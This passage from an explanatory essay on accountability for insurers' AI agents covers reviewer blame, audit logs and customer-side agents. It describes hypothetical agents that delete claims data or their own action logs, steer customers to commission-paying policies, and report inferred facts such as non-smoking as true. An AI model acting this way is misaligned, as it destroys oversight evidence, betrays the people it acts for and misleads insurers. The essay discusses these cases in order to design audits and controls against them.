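A short review doesn't always excuse the reviewer. If Owen's bank statement had been on the screen with the March payment highlighted, two minutes would have been plenty. Some claims are simple to refuse, such as one for an accident a month after the customer cancelled the policy in writing. Nadia would also deserve blame if she knowingly signed a false statement that she had independently investigated the claim.

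Insurers could reduce this problem by defining what a reviewer's approval certifies. Nadia might certify only that the letter matches the file and that nothing visible contradicts it, which she could honestly do in two minutes. The insurer would then have to stop telling regulators that a person had decided the claim, which is probably why few insurers would volunteer to define approval this way.

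The opposite danger is that everyone uses the crumple zone as an excuse and points to somebody else. The manager can say they followed a budget, the engineer a specification, and the vendor the contract. The insurer therefore needs to name a person who controls the workload and the permissions and answers for the results. Version 5.0 of the supplement already includes questions about which role maintains the AI programme and how the insurer assigns responsibility for governance. For Owen's claim, the most useful answer would be the name of the manager who could have given Nadia more time.

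### Records of who knew what

An investigator who opens Owen's file a year later may get a misleading picture of what Nadia knew:

| Date | Event | What Nadia's screen would show that day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Owen pays; someone records the payment under a mistyped policy number | No payment |
| 3 April | Nadia writes to her manager that two minutes is too short to check payment histories | No payment |
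| 14 April | Nadia approves the refusal | No payment; status "lapsed" |
| 2 May | Billing finds the payment and enters it with its true date | Payment on 1 March |

After 2 May, the file contains a payment dated 1 March and an approval dated 14 April. Anyone reading it would conclude that Nadia overlooked a payment that was on her screen. To avoid this, the system has to store both the date each fact became true and the date it was first added to the record. The investigator can then recreate the screen as it was on 14 April.

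The table also shows that the insurer as a whole had Owen's money for six weeks before it refused his claim. Neither Nadia nor the agents knew that, but the insurer can hardly claim that it couldn't have known about the payment. Although an individual's blame should depend on what she could see, the insurer's duty to pay should not, because the insurer was responsible for connecting the payment to the policy.

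For the agents, the insurer needs a record of the exact versions of the documents they read and of the instructions, model version and permissions in force at the time. Imsirovic pointed out that an AI system may now include the model, the prompt, the information it retrieves, its memory, its tools and its permissions. A log that records only the model would leave out most of what determined the outcome.

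The records about managers are easier to forget. Nadia's message of 3 April matters more than anything in Owen's file, because from that day her manager knew the review didn't work as described. The insurer should also keep records of its workload decisions, the results of any planted errors, earlier complaints about false lapses, and what anyone did about them. Imsirovic called a monitoring dashboard that never changes anything "weak evidence" of control. He would expect a company to give an example of a person who challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process.

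For the vendor, the equivalent records are its test results, its notices of updates, and any reports of the same fault from other insurers.

One weakness of logs is that the company keeping them is usually the one under investigation. Version 7.0 therefore pairs examiners' questions with requests for supporting documents, so that examiners need not rely on the insurer's description of its controls. Examiners decide, under the NAIC's existing handbooks, when a description is enough.

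An agent could also destroy the evidence of who decided what. Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada gave the working group the example of an agent that deletes the company's claims data to free storage space. No agent should have permission to change or delete the log of its own actions, and the insurer should keep a copy somewhere its agents can't access.

Privacy is a harder problem because customers may want an insurer to delete what its agent has stored about them, but that information may be the only proof of why the agent refused a claim. Imsirovic asked whether the insurer could delete it. One sensible compromise is to remove the information from the agent's working memory, so that it can't influence new decisions, and keep a sealed copy until the time for disputes has passed.

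### Agents that act for customers

Insurers control the agents discussed so far, but customers can also use agents, for example to compare policies, file claims or move savings. *AI agents are already calling insurers, warns Guardian Life tech chief* (Insurance Business, October 2026) reported a warning from the life insurer Guardian Life that customers' agents had begun contacting insurers.

National Law Review, drawing on a forthcoming article by the law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher, describes an agent that could watch a customer's accounts, notice a rise in her premium, choose a new insurer and cancel the old policy without involving her at any step. Many people stay with a worse insurer because switching is tedious, so they could benefit a great deal from such an agent. But the insurer has to know whether the customer has authorized the agent to act for her, and she has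 to know whether it is acting in her interest.

Suppose an agent contacts a pension provider, gives Ruth's name, date of birth and account number, and asks to withdraw $20,000. Those details don't prove that Ruth authorized the withdrawal, because a thief's agent might have them too.

The provider needs to know that Ruth authorised this particular agent, what she allowed it to do, up to what amount and until when. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* recommends secure identity checks and clear "scopes of authorization" for such systems. Permission to ask for quotes shouldn't also let the agent cancel a policy. Ruth needs to be able to revoke her permission, and the provider should check just before it acts that she hasn't. For a large withdrawal, it should also contact Ruth directly, using details it had before the agent appeared.

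This will annoy people who use an agent to avoid phone calls. It will also be hard for the customers who need help most, such as someone with early dementia whose daughter set up the agent. The provider may then have to verify the daughter's legal authority first, a problem that long predates AI agents.

A customer's agent may have reasons to favour someone else. Suppose a driver, Elena, asks her agent for the cheapest suitable car insurance. One policy costs $900 a year. Another with the same cover costs $960 and earns the agent's maker a $50 commission. If the agent chooses the second policy, Elena pays $60 more than she needed to and will probably never find out.

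Under the law of agency, an agent is someone who has agreed to act on another person's behalf and under that person's control, and who owes that person loyalty. Software can't agree to anything in this sense, so Consumer Reports argues that the legal obligations must rest on the organisation that operates it. Consumer Reports is developing agents for consumers and presumably wants to be such an organisation, but the argument holds regardless.

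Bartholomew's proposals include independent audits, protection against self-dealing, an "off" switch, and labels for agents similar to nutrition labels on food. A simple audit could test loyalty by giving the agent the same request many times while changing which insurer pays the commission. If the recommendations follow the commission, the agent is disloyal, regardless of its label. This test wouldn't detect an agent that is loyal but bad at reading exclusions.

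National Law Review raises the case of an agent that applies for a more expensive mortgage because the lender pays the agent's maker a referral fee. It asks whether the customer is bound and whether the platform or the lender is responsible. These questions are still difficult, and the fairest answer probably depends on what each side knew.

If Elena authorised a purchase and her agent misread the policy, the insurer sold what the agent asked for. It seems reasonable to treat the purchase as Elena's and let her claim from the agent's maker, though the maker may try to prevent this in its terms of service. If she authorised only quotes, and the permission the insurer received made this clear, the insurer should cancel the sale and return her money. If the insurer paid for the recommendation, it has a much weaker case for holding her to the policy.

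Some mistakes leave a customer with nobody to claim from. Elena's agent might cancel her old policy on Monday and start the new one on Tuesday. If she has an accident on Monday night, neither insurer covers her. The old insurer could prevent this by asking for the new policy's start date before it accepts a cancellation from an agent.

False statements may cause the worst disputes. Imagine that Elena also applies for life insurance. Her agent sees no record of her buying cigarettes for two years, so it tells the insurer's agent that she doesn't smoke. But she does, and buys her cigarettes with cash. After her death, the insurer finds out and refuses to pay her children because the application was false, even though it never asked Elena whether she smoked and she never said that she didn't.

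The insurer's agent should have recorded the answer as an inference by another program and asked Elena to confirm it before cover began. She may not read the request carefully, since she delegated the application to avoid reading forms, so the insurer should ask her about only the few answers that could void the policy and state beside each one what her family would lose if it were wrong.
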